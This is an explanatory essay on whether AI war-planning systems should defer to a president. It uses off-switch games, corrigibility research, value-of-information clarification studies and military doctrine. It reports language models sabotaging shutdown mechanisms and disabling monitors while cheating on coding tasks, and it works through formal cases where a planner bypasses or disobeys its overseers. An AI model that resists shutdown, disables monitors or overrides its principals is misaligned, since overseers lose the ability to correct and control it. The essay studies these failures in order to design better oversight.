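The case for deferring to the president also requires that the president's choices follow from the aim at least fairly well, and it weakens if leaders are mistaken or inconsistent. Even a sensible president needs to know what a plan will do. The off-switch calculation assumes the human knows the plan's true worth, −100 or 80. A real president would judge the broad campaign from forecasts of casualties and time, which the planner might have produced. The gain of 32 depends on those forecasts being honest and roughly right.

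*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a true payoff to discover. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If there is no rate at which the islanders' safety can be traded against the prevention of the next invasion, no single number can represent the campaign's worth to the president. The paper grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but it distinguishes uncertainty about which payoffs a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has any.

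That objection counts at least as much against a fixed scoring rule, which also puts everything on one scale and leaves no room for doubt about the numbers. It also applies to human staffs that weight their criteria. But an uncertain planner has a particular weakness in that it could keep questioning a president who is torn between two values, treat each answer as evidence, and become confident in an exchange rate between them that the president never had.

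## When deference to leaders fails

In the off-switch game, a planner does better by submitting the broad campaign to the president than by launching it or dropping it. This holds only if the president judges the plan correctly, the planner has the right list of aims and payoffs, both have the same evidence, the planner still has something to learn, and outcomes can be compared on one scale. A war can violate any of these conditions, and the planner may then have a reason to go around the president.

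### Presidents who misjudge the plan

Suppose the president misjudges the campaign with probability *e*, approving it when it would be a disaster or refusing it when it would work. The planner still gives a 0.4 probability to aim B, removing the neighbor's government. With the same island payoffs as before, submitting the campaign is worth

0.6 × *e* × (−100) + 0.4 × (1 − *e*) × 80 = 32 − 92*e*

Dropping the plan is worth 0, so submitting it is better only when *e* is below about 0.35. Most presidents would probably meet that requirement, but it becomes stricter as the planner becomes surer of the aim.

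| Probability of aim B | Best choice without asking | Worth of submitting | Submitting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Drop (0) | 32 − 92*e* | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Launch (62) | 72 − 82*e* | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | Launch (78.2) | 79.2 − 80.2*e* | 0.012 |
| 1 | Launch (80) | 80 − 80*e* | 0 |

A planner that is 99 percent sure of aim B would start the campaign on its own if it thought the president got more than about one in 80 such decisions wrong.

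Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a machine whose estimate of a plan's worth follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

gain from submitting = *σ*² × (how sharply approval rises with the plan's worth) − |*μ*| × P(the human overrules the machine's best guess)

The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and the human's good judgment. The second is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper gives an example where the second term should outweigh the first, in which a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

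The island calculation assumes, harshly, that a mistaken president picks the worse option however bad it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticizes earlier work for a similar assumption and instead assumes that people err mostly when two options are close in value. Even then, deferring is never the best choice for a machine that is certain what an imperfect human wants. The paper tests this with 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. Machines that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

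With two machines, the pattern can reverse. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports cases where one machine was unsure whether its interests conflicted with the other's and sought more supervision as the human became less reliable.

A president also gives orders, and a planner could decide which ones to follow. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders. It proves that obeying every order is the robot's best policy only if the person never errs. Otherwise, the robot can serve the person better by sometimes disobeying. The robot disobeys more as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best available action.

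That assumes the robot considers everything the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that left some out disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were too obedient but still did better than those that simply followed orders. A planner whose aims leave out the nervous ally could likewise disobey too often, because it may treat the president's refusal of the limited strike as a mistake.

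Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each, taken alone, would be the best choice under some set of preferences. If too many orders fail this test, the robot probably has the wrong features and should keep obeying. For now, they advise building robots that err on the side of obedience.

### Mistakes inside the planner

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether a machine that ignores a mistaken shutdown order has a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues represent the first view. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, represents the second, and argues that the machine may be the one that is mistaken. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game.)

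A single sign error can make the planner prefer to launch without asking the president. Suppose a contractor enters the value of the broad campaign under aim A, restoring the border, as 100 instead of −100. The planner then calculates the value of launching as 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, instead of −28. It expects a president with either aim to approve, so it can only interpret a refusal as a mistake. If it assigns any probability to such mistakes, it prefers launching to asking first.

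Carey's example works the same way. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error that makes the risky action look good in both cases. There is a 5 percent chance that the machine is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

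If engineers hard-wire the machine to shut down on command, the expected result rises to 0.9. But the machine avoids the place where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy machines shut down too. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if it loses some reward by avoiding the switch.

A trial period does not always reveal the fault either. Suppose a planner's software records "pause the strikes" and "end the strikes" as the same order. It would appear to predict the president perfectly throughout the trial, but afterwards it would pause the strikes whenever the president wanted to end them.

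Carey's main point is that an off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right, because people use it when everything else has failed. He wants a shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is small enough for engineers to verify. This seems right for war planning, where the payoffs are guesses that nobody can test on a real war beforehand. But a planner could still work around the module.

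### When the president and the planner know different things

The basic game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive human would want it to. One condition is that the machine knows what the human has observed. Both assumptions may fail in a war, since the AI planner may have more sensor data than a person could read in a lifetime, and the president may have information that the planner lacks.

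*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example about deleting files to show how deference can fail. The human knows which version of an operating system the computer runs, and the machine knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
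|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human should refuse on the old system, where the average result is −1, and approve on the new one, where it is 2. The expected result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the expected result rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human never makes a mistake and both want the same thing.

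Giving the human more information is an obvious remedy, but it can lead the machine to defer less often. In a variant with three system versions, the machine always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the best policy is for the machine to run one kind of code without asking. The expected result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human makes fewer of the decisions.

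Letting the machine send one more message can likewise change it from always asking to almost never asking. But if it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer at no loss. A planner that briefs a president in two pages can pass on only a small part of what it has observed.

Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases occur outside their examples. They also note that the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one people want, because the payoffs may leave out something those people care about. A government would usually accept a somewhat worse expected result to avoid an unauthorized strike.

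### When the planner has nothing left to learn

A planner that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned enough. LessWrong's entry on *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine might do better by watching people until it has worked out the goal than by letting them shut it down, and after that it would learn nothing new from their objections.

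Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If the machine has other sources, it may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the president in the island example misjudges the campaign 5 percent of the time. Submitting the campaign for approval is then worth 32 − 92 × 0.05 = 27.4. If recordings of cabinet meetings would reveal the aim with certainty, the planner could study them and launch only under aim B, for an expected value of 0.4 × 80 = 32. Better access to the president's conversations would therefore make the planner less likely to seek the president's approval.

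A planner that is certain of the president's aim is dangerous if it is wrong, perhaps because the aim has changed since the recordings. If it has learned the aim correctly, it is arguably giving the president what the president wants. Keeping the planner permanently uncertain would help only if it were uncertain about the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) covers a dispute on this between the organizations of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who raised the problem, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. It gives the example of a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of their favorite color. A war planner could similarly be unsure which port to strike first but certain that the president wants to strike a port.

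### Choices a president cannot rank

A president may be unable to rank the islanders' safety against preventing the next invasion, but still have to tell the planner which matters more. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine. She may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. Developers create the same problem when they train language models on people's choices between two answers without letting them decline to choose.

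This affects the first calculation. If the president's answers look like coin tosses, the planner may estimate *e* at 0.5, well above the 0.35 at which submitting the campaign stops being worthwhile. It would then drop the campaign without showing it to the president, even though the president hasn't made any mistake.

The remedy is to let the president answer "I can't rank these" and have the planner keep a separate score for each value. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, if the human is rational and the machine is uncertain, neither acting nor doing nothing is then better on every score than deferring. The paper also predicts that such a machine would defer more often, because several scores are harder to learn than one. The drawback is that many plans would be better on one score and worse on another, so the planner could not rank them and would give the president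 a long list.

### Deference as a rule

The alternative is to require deference regardless of what the planner believes about the president. Writing the requirement into a prompt is not enough. In tests that Benavoli and colleagues describe, leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritize over other instructions.

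A fixed bonus for obeying can also fail. If obeying earns 50 points and the planner thinks the campaign is worth 80, it will launch the campaign. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, meaning the machine compares its options on obedience first and uses the mission's value only to break ties.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets the same effect with ordinary numbers by capping what the mission can be worth. His machine has five separate scores, in this order: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Suppose a planner has only the first and last scores, and its mission is worth between −100 and 100. It might score +*w* for submitting a plan and −*w* for acting alone. Acting alone could then gain at most 200 on the mission but would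 lose 2*w* on approval, so any *w* above 100 makes the planner submit.

Such a planner would submit even the limited strike, which the uncertain planner had no reason to submit. It also defers regardless of what it and its leaders each know. But in the file-deletion game, always asking reduces the payoff from 1.75 to 1.

Nayebi proves that the machine always waits for approval in a one-step game. When the game has many steps and the machine has learned its scores imperfectly, he proves only an upper limit on the chance of a violation, and that limit rises with the errors in learning and planning. His proof that the human benefits also requires an overseer who stops every plan that looks harmful on the available evidence, because a machine that always waits for approval can still do harm if its overseer lets harmful plans through.

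There are also practical obstacles. He says current tests of honesty and side effects work on exchanges of about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long article, and a war plan is much longer. Ranking caution above the task is also awkward in war, where intended effects such as sinking a ship are irreversible. Builders would have to decide which irreversible effects to exempt, or the planner would favor plans that do very little.

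In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) starts with almost any goal, including a wrong one, and changes how the machine scores its actions. He first lets the machine refuse updates, such as a shutdown or a new goal, without effort or penalty, so it has no reason to try to block them. He then scores every action as if the machine were going to refuse updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

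Suppose a planner is running a blockade and the president may recall the ships. The figures here are invented, with a bonus of 1.

| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, ignore a recall | 60 | 60 |
| Jam the recall channel, then blockade, accepting any recall | 55 | 56 |
| Blockade, accept a recall | 40 | 61 |

Under the original scores, the planner ignores the recall, and if its builders only forbid ignoring it, the planner jams the channel. It runs the same blockade under the new scores but turns back when told to.

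Hudson tried a version of this on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 percent with the transformed goal. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, so the method made them accept shutdown but did not make them behave better beforehand.

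The method needs designated channels for updates, and blocking those channels has to lower the machine's score at least a little. The machine also has to optimize only the score for its current action, not future scores. For a war planner, the larger gap is that the method makes the machine accept a stop order but doesn't make it ask first. A planner with the transformed goal could launch the broad campaign and call it off when the president objected, but the missiles might have landed by then. A government would also need Nayebi's requirement that the machine wait.

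### Mistaken orders and unlawful ones

An officer who thinks a lawful order is mistaken is supposed to object and then carry it out. This duty doesn't depend on the president probably being right. As Feaver puts it, civilians have a right to be wrong. By contrast, a planner that is uncertain about the aim defers because the president's decision is good evidence about it, and stops deferring when that evidence looks poor. The rule-based designs are therefore closer to the officer's duty, and Nayebi's also leaves room for the objection because it ranks honesty above the task.

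The resemblance is weaker when the president orders the planner to do something, because these designs are mostly about stopping the machine. In Nayebi's game, the human can only approve or stop what the machine proposes. In Hudson's, the human can replace the machine's goal, so a president who wanted a campaign the planner rated badly could give the planner a new goal, which it would pursue.

Rules do badly with unlawful orders. American officers must refuse plainly criminal orders. If the president ordered an AI planner to shell the island's hospital so that the garrison would surrender sooner, Hudson's planner would accept the new goal as long as it came through the designated channel. Hudson warns that an update could turn a machine from broadly beneficial goals to private interests, but he leaves the decision about who may send updates to regulation, company commitments or oversight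 bodies. Nayebi's planner might score the shelling badly because it is irreversible, but none of its five scores concerns the law.

The uncertain planner would probably treat the order as evidence that the president cares more about speed than it had estimated. It might refuse if it concluded that the president had made a mistake, but the same reasoning would let it refuse lawful orders it rated poorly.

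Builders could have the planner treat orders to stop differently from orders to attack. It would accept any authorized order to stop, but an authorized order to attack would also have to pass a list of prohibitions that the president could not change through the channel used to give orders. The two rules would rarely conflict, because an order to hold fire is rarely unlawful. But the planner would need to apply the law correctly, and it might refuse a lawful strike on a barracks that it had mistaken for a hospital. Stopping can also do harm. If the navy were escorting boats of evacuated islanders, a planner that accepted every order to stop would call off the escort when told to and leave the evacuees under fire.

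## When the planner should ask and when it should act

If the planner checks every step with the president, it will lose chances while it waits. If it never checks, it may fight for the wrong aim. Decision theorists have had a way of comparing these risks since the 1960s. A question's value of information is how much better the planner expects to do after hearing the answer than by acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models:

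value of a question = expected worth of the best plan after the answer − worth of the best plan now

They then subtract a charge for the user's time and effort, and the model asks only if something is left over.

### What an answer is worth

With the same island probabilities and payoffs as before, the planner's best choice without asking is the limited strike, worth 40 on average. If the president answers clearly and correctly, it can choose the limited strike under aim A (restoring the border), worth 60, and the broad campaign under aim B (removing the neighbor's government), worth 80:

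0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 68

Asking the question is therefore worth 28. All of the gain comes from cases where the president wants aim B, because under aim A the planner would have chosen the limited strike without asking.

Suppose the neighbor is digging in, and each hour of delay reduces the value of the planner's next action by 5. Waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than 5.6 hours. The planner should therefore accept a four-hour wait, which loses 20, but not a six-hour wait, which loses 30.

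Answers can also be wrong. The president may misunderstand the question, or an aide may garble the reply. If the answer is "aim B" and it is right, the planner gains 70 by switching from the limited strike to the broad campaign. If the president really wants aim A, switching costs 160, the difference between 60 and −100. With an answer that is right with probability *r* under either aim, the question is worth

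*r* × 0.4 × 70 − (1 − *r*) × 0.6 × 160 = 28*r* − 96(1 − *r*)

At 80 percent reliability, the value of asking is only 3.2, enough to justify about 38 minutes of waiting. Below about 77 percent, asking has no value, because the planner would do best to stay with the limited strike whatever the president answered.

| Reply time | Asking pays if the answer is more reliable than |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 77% |
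| 1 hour | 81% |
| 2 hours | 85% |
| 4 hours | 94% |
| 5.6 hours or more | Never |

A second answer can help a great deal. If the planner gets two answers that are each 80 percent reliable, with unrelated errors, and launches the broad campaign only when both favor aim B, the two answers together are worth about 14. Asking the same tired president the same confusing question twice would not achieve this, because the errors would probably repeat.

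An answer can also tell the planner a lot about the aim without changing the plan. At 75 percent reliability, an answer of "aim B" raises that aim's probability from 40 to 67 percent, but the broad campaign becomes the better choice only at about 70 percent. A planner told to keep asking until it was confident would therefore waste time on some questions. It could also stop asking too soon when a small remaining doubt concerned a disastrous outcome. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing a game of guessing animals, where a right answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. Across all their tasks, weighing each question's value matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

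### How REVOIR chooses

A president rarely picks from two labeled aims, so a practical planner has to do this arithmetic with ordinary language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes a program from September 2026, called REVOIR, that does so without extra training. At each turn it goes through four steps:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR treats the scores as probabilities.
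2. The model drafts possible questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, revises the probabilities, and estimates how well it could then act.
3. It estimates the worth of acting immediately. If the user can object afterward, it also simulates the correction and its own second attempt.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading and writing the messages, then asks or acts, whichever scores higher.

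The third step gives the planner another option on the island. It could launch the limited strike at once and let the president say whether that was enough. Under aim A, the strike is worth 60 as before. Under aim B, the broad campaign follows, but the strike has warned the neighbor and taken *k* off the campaign's value. Acting first is then worth

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (80 − *k*) = 68 − 0.4*k*

Asking and waiting four hours is worth 68 − 20 = 48, so striking first is better if *k* is below 50. If *k* reaches 70, the campaign is no better than stopping after the limited strike, and the president's correction comes too late to help.

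The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of these preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by around 6 percentage points. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions.

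Another test of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions. When the simulated user could correct a bad answer, REVOIR asked less and relied on corrections, while the rival methods asked for more clarification. A variant designed only to reduce its uncertainty kept asking. With a small model, it asked about nine questions per conversation, and its answers were no better than those REVOIR gave after five or six.

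When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning agents, the agents asked for less clarification, and their answers did not consistently improve. The researchers think the agents used the extra reasoning mostly to compose an answer and little of it to consider whether they had understood the question.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking test it had to finish asking questions before it began to act. A war planner would have to keep asking while it acts. The users in the test were language models, and a president may have less patience for explaining preferences.

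### How often models ask

Language models mostly learn to answer questions, which *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives as one reason they are poor at judging when to ask one. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured how often three OpenAI models asked for clarification in a puzzle. A person described a piece, sometimes vaguely, and the model had to pick it out from 24 similar ones.

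| Model | Asked when shown images | Asked when given text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% of turns | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

The newest of the three models asked less than GPT-5, so newer models do not necessarily ask more. The models became less certain when the instruction was vague, but when the board held look-alike pieces, their certainty hardly fell even though errors rose from 19 to 50 percent. A planner might likewise confidently confuse two similar aims, such as recovering the island and recovering it in a condition the neighbor could accept.

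People often missed the mistakes too. In a study with 210 participants, those who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78 percent of wrong placements. Acceptance fell to 36 percent when the message described the chosen piece exactly and expressed doubt on some of the turns that the researchers knew were wrong. When the doubts were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted half the wrong placements and rejected many more of the right ones.

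Newer systems still ask rarely. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described web tasks to nine models in their own words. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked roughly one question for every five runs, and only 24 percent of the questions concerned something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting did not improve task completion, which went from 43 to 42 percent. In most of the runs that lost points, the model had addressed what the user asked for but got part of it wrong, which more questions would not fix.

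The information models fail to ask for may matter more than how rarely they ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed different parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks and tested agents in more than 20,000 runs. Without a clear goal, agents often got stuck, and some asked for help. When the instructions left out the rules about what they could touch, agents finished 78 percent of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but followed those rules in only 5 percent of runs. The test is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules. But an island planner that did not know about a forbidden border could fail in the same way, by producing a complete plan that crosses it.

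The software used to run a model also affects whether it asks for help or stops. In one of the four programs that Huang and colleagues used, agents asked for clarification in 27 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9 to 11 percent in the others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found a similar effect in coding agents facing faults they could not fix. The agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6 percent of runs, after seven or eight steps on average, but usually carried on. Two GPT-5.6 models made 10 or 11 further tool calls, but only two to four once they had a tool for handing the problem to a person. However, encouraging agents to hand over problems risked making them give up on faults they could have repaired.

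Agents also ask too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that they should carry out and one that they should decline or query. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Some agents canceled a traveler's flight, found that no suitable replacement existed, and only then raised the problem. The models date from before the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the tested models that were better at carrying out tasks were not reliably better at judging when to stop.

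### Delay, secrecy and acts nobody can undo

REVOIR's mathematical guarantee is that an answer cannot make things worse on average, leaving aside the burden of asking. This assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows, not the available actions or their value. That is reasonable when the task is making an omelet, but in a war the enemy can move while the planner waits for an answer, which can change both.

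The loss from waiting would rarely be a steady 5 an hour. Suppose a convoy with air-defense missiles will reach the island in three hours and take 40 off the value of any attack. A two-hour wait for an answer may then lose almost nothing, while a four-hour wait loses more than the answer is worth. The neighbor could also jam messages to lengthen the wait, or keep its provocations just below the level at which a local commander may respond without asking. The Marine Corps Association (2025) published a similar complaint that the American system for delegating authority depends on communications and takes a long time, and that opponents exploit the delay to act faster than American forces can.

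Leaders may not have time to answer every question. A question worth 28 that needs 20 minutes of discussion yields 1.4 per minute, while one worth 12 that the president can settle in three minutes yields 4. If the president has only a few minutes, the planner should ask the quicker question first. REVOIR handles the user's time more simply, since the factual test penalizes messages only when they exceed a set number of words. The value of a president's hour during a war is harder to estimate, and a hurried reply is also less reliable.

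Questions can also leak plans. Anyone who intercepts "May we fly over the capital?" learns that the planner is considering a campaign on the mainland. If there is a 5 percent chance of a leak and a leak would mean a loss of 100, asking carries an expected loss of 5, the same as an hour's delay. Consulting more people raises the risk. None of these tests of asking includes an eavesdropper.

Finally, a correction is useful only if somebody can still act on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits every later correction, so its disadvantages include the options it rules out. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how much would be lost if its instructions changed late, and its classes also apply to the island.

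| Kind of action | Island example | If the president objects afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the planner | Compare two landing beaches | No cost |
| Reversible | Move the transports closer | Fuel and time to bring them back |
| Can be compensated for | Seize a merchant ship | Release it and pay the owner |
| Irreversible | Sink a warship | Nothing restores the ship or its crew |

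Reversible and irreversible actions are harder to tell apart in war than in software. The transports can sail home, but the neighbor may have seen them and mined the beach. Doing nothing can also be irreversible if the convoy arrives in the meantime.

### What officers settle in advance

Military headquarters usually decide beforehand which actions need permission and which events require a report, instead of calculating the value of each question as it comes up.

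A withheld authority is a power that a higher level keeps for itself, so that subordinates have to ask before using it. Kennedy withheld the power to board ships during the quarantine of Cuba. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a training paper for American headquarters, describes authority as both permission to act and the limits on it. Its examples of limits include President Barack Obama's decision in March 2011 not to send ground troops to Libya, which planners had to work within. Some powers cannot move down the chain at all. A combatant commander cannot delegate the full command authority that comes with the post, though a narrower form, operational control, can go to subordinates. (A newer edition of the paper appeared in May 2026, according to a National Defense University reading list.)

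Reporting rules specify what commanders need to be told, rather than what needs their permission. Commanders list their critical information requirements, which NDU Press (2024) divides into facts about the enemy and surroundings and facts about their own forces. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020) advises staffs to write these lists during planning and tie them to particular decisions. Under a typical entry, the commander should consider a certain action if certain conditions hold. This is close to value of information, since the staff has to identify a decision that the information could change.

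The same paper separates these requirements from "wake-up criteria", the events that justify disturbing a senior officer outside scheduled briefings. In its sample table, a death requires notifying all five senior posts listed, while a minor clash requires notifying only one. Headquarters should also specify whether an email counts as notification, who must receive it and how quickly. An AI planner would need the same details, because the president may not see a warning emailed at 3 a.m. in time.

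Unlike REVOIR's method, fixed lists work even when the planner is confidently wrong, and leaders can read and change them. If the list included sinking the fleet, the planner would have to ask permission even if it was certain of aim B. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) offers some evidence for such checks. The study tested agents that undid correct work after users wrongly accused them of mistakes. Blocking destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this overcorrection by about 72 percent. A war planner could face the same problem if the enemy sent it false reports of mistakes.

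The lists also go out of date. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation every day during an exercise but did not deliberately recheck the assumptions behind its plan. When its leaders ordered new information requirements halfway through, the staff at first struggled to write them. Long lists slow everyone down. Joint Staff J7 warns that when a headquarters delegates a decision but still demands the related reports, subordinates act more slowly and senior officers get drawn into minor matters. A list doesn't cover what its writers failed to foresee, such as the warning shots that Anderson and McNamara argued over in 1962.

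### A rule for asking

Engineers have proposed simple combinations of the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent seek human help if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the chance of error by the severity of the consequences, blocks direct action if the result is too high, and uses reversibility to decide which alternatives are available. But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that a reversible action can still hurt people before anyone compensates them, so reversibility cannot replace limits on severity and authority.

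These rules are a good start, but they treat waiting as the safe choice. A war planner also has to count what happens while it waits. A workable procedure would be:

1. If leaders have withheld the power to take the step, ask for permission. Meanwhile, do preparatory work that suits every likely answer.
2. If no plausible answer would change the step, take it and report it.
3. If an answer could change the step, multiply the chance of a change by the cost of correcting the step afterward. If the result is less than the cost of waiting, act, tell the leader and invite a correction.
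4. Otherwise, ask if the answer is worth more than the wait, allowing for its reliability. If it is not, take the best step on current evidence, within the existing limits.

Suppose the president takes two hours to reply, the delay carries a penalty of 10, and there is a 0.4 chance that the answer would change the plan. The correction penalties below are invented.

| Next step | Cost of correcting it later | Expected cost of acting first | Choice |
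|---|---|---|---|
| Move the transports closer | 5 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | Act and report |
| Seize a merchant ship | 20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | Act, but it is close |
| Strike the garrison | 50 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | Ask, if the reply is at least 85% reliable |
| Sink the fleet in port | Power withheld | Not relevant | Ask for permission |

Reply time is the easiest input to estimate because headquarters can measure it in exercises, though an enemy may make it longer. Staffs can also say roughly which steps they could reverse. The harm from delay depends on enemy plans that staffs can only partly see, and the payoffs are guesses about how a president would value outcomes that have not happened. The chance of a change comes from the planner's probabilities for each aim. The puzzle study gives reason to distrust those probabilities, because the models' stated uncertainty was only a little better than chance at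 separating their right choices from their wrong ones.

Reliability may be the hardest input to estimate, since nobody can check a president's answer against a record of the true aim. Small errors in the estimate matter. In the island example, the question is worth 9.4 if the answer is 85 percent reliable, 3.2 at 80 percent and nothing at 77 percent. Planners could help by showing the reliability at which the choice changes. An officer may not know whether a reply relayed by a tired aide is 80 or 85 percent reliable, but can probably tell whether it meets a threshold of 94 percent.

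Higher stakes can make a quick question less useful. If a mistaken broad campaign were worth −200 instead of −100, an 80 percent reliable answer would have no value, because the planner could not safely launch the campaign based on it. The answer would have to be at least 85 percent reliable to change the plan, even if it came immediately. When a mistake would be this harmful, the planner should ask for confirmation through a separate channel or stay with the limited strike.

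## Commander's intent: acting when orders run out

The rule for asking helps an AI planner only when somebody can answer, and lists of withheld powers cover only the cases their writers foresaw. For other cases, armies have an older method called commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when their orders no longer fit. Mission command is the wider practice of stating the purpose and leaving the method to subordinates.

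### From Jena to current doctrine

After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and needed authority to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, because he trusted no plan beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. The army tried the method in three wars between 1864 and 1870 and wrote it into its regulations in 1888. Germans called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces its doctrine to these reforms.

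A Prussian officer could be faulted for obeying an order. In *Mission Command* (2009), the Canadian defense scientist Keith Stewart retells the story of a major who defended a tactical blunder by saying he had followed his superior's order. Prince Frederick Charles answered that the king had made him a major because he would "know when not to obey his orders".

German armies did not always live up to such stories. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the historian David Stahel argues that *Auftragstaktik* had no "golden age" and that officers understood it differently, if they adopted it at all. Modern armies have a similar gap between doctrine and practice. While the U.S. Army was rewriting its manual, General Stephen Townsend said in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere".

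NATO has nevertheless made mission command its overall philosophy, and the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces all teach a version of it (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Australia has recently become more cautious. In *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force places mission command at one end of a spectrum and prescriptive command, which means detailed orders and strict compliance, at the other. It still prefers mission command but expects commanders to mix the two.

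Its example is General John Monash's attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918. Monash wanted tanks to lead. His subordinates wanted infantry to lead behind moving artillery fire, and he accepted their plan because he thought either would work and they would fight harder for their own. Once the fighting started, he allowed no departures from the plan. His troops took the village in 93 minutes.

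### One order and what overtakes it

American doctrine defines intent as the purpose of an operation and the desired military end state. Commanders usually add a few key tasks that the force must do however it handles the rest. Australian doctrine lists purpose, method and end state instead.

Suppose a company lands on the island by night, ahead of the brigade that will take the airfield. Its captain has this order from the battalion commander.

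| Part of the order | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Blow up the river bridge by 4 a.m. |
| Purpose | Keep reinforcements away from the airfield until the brigade lands at dawn |
| Key tasks | Block the road from the harbor; keep the hospital within reach of the islanders |
| End state | The garrison is cut off and the hospital is working |

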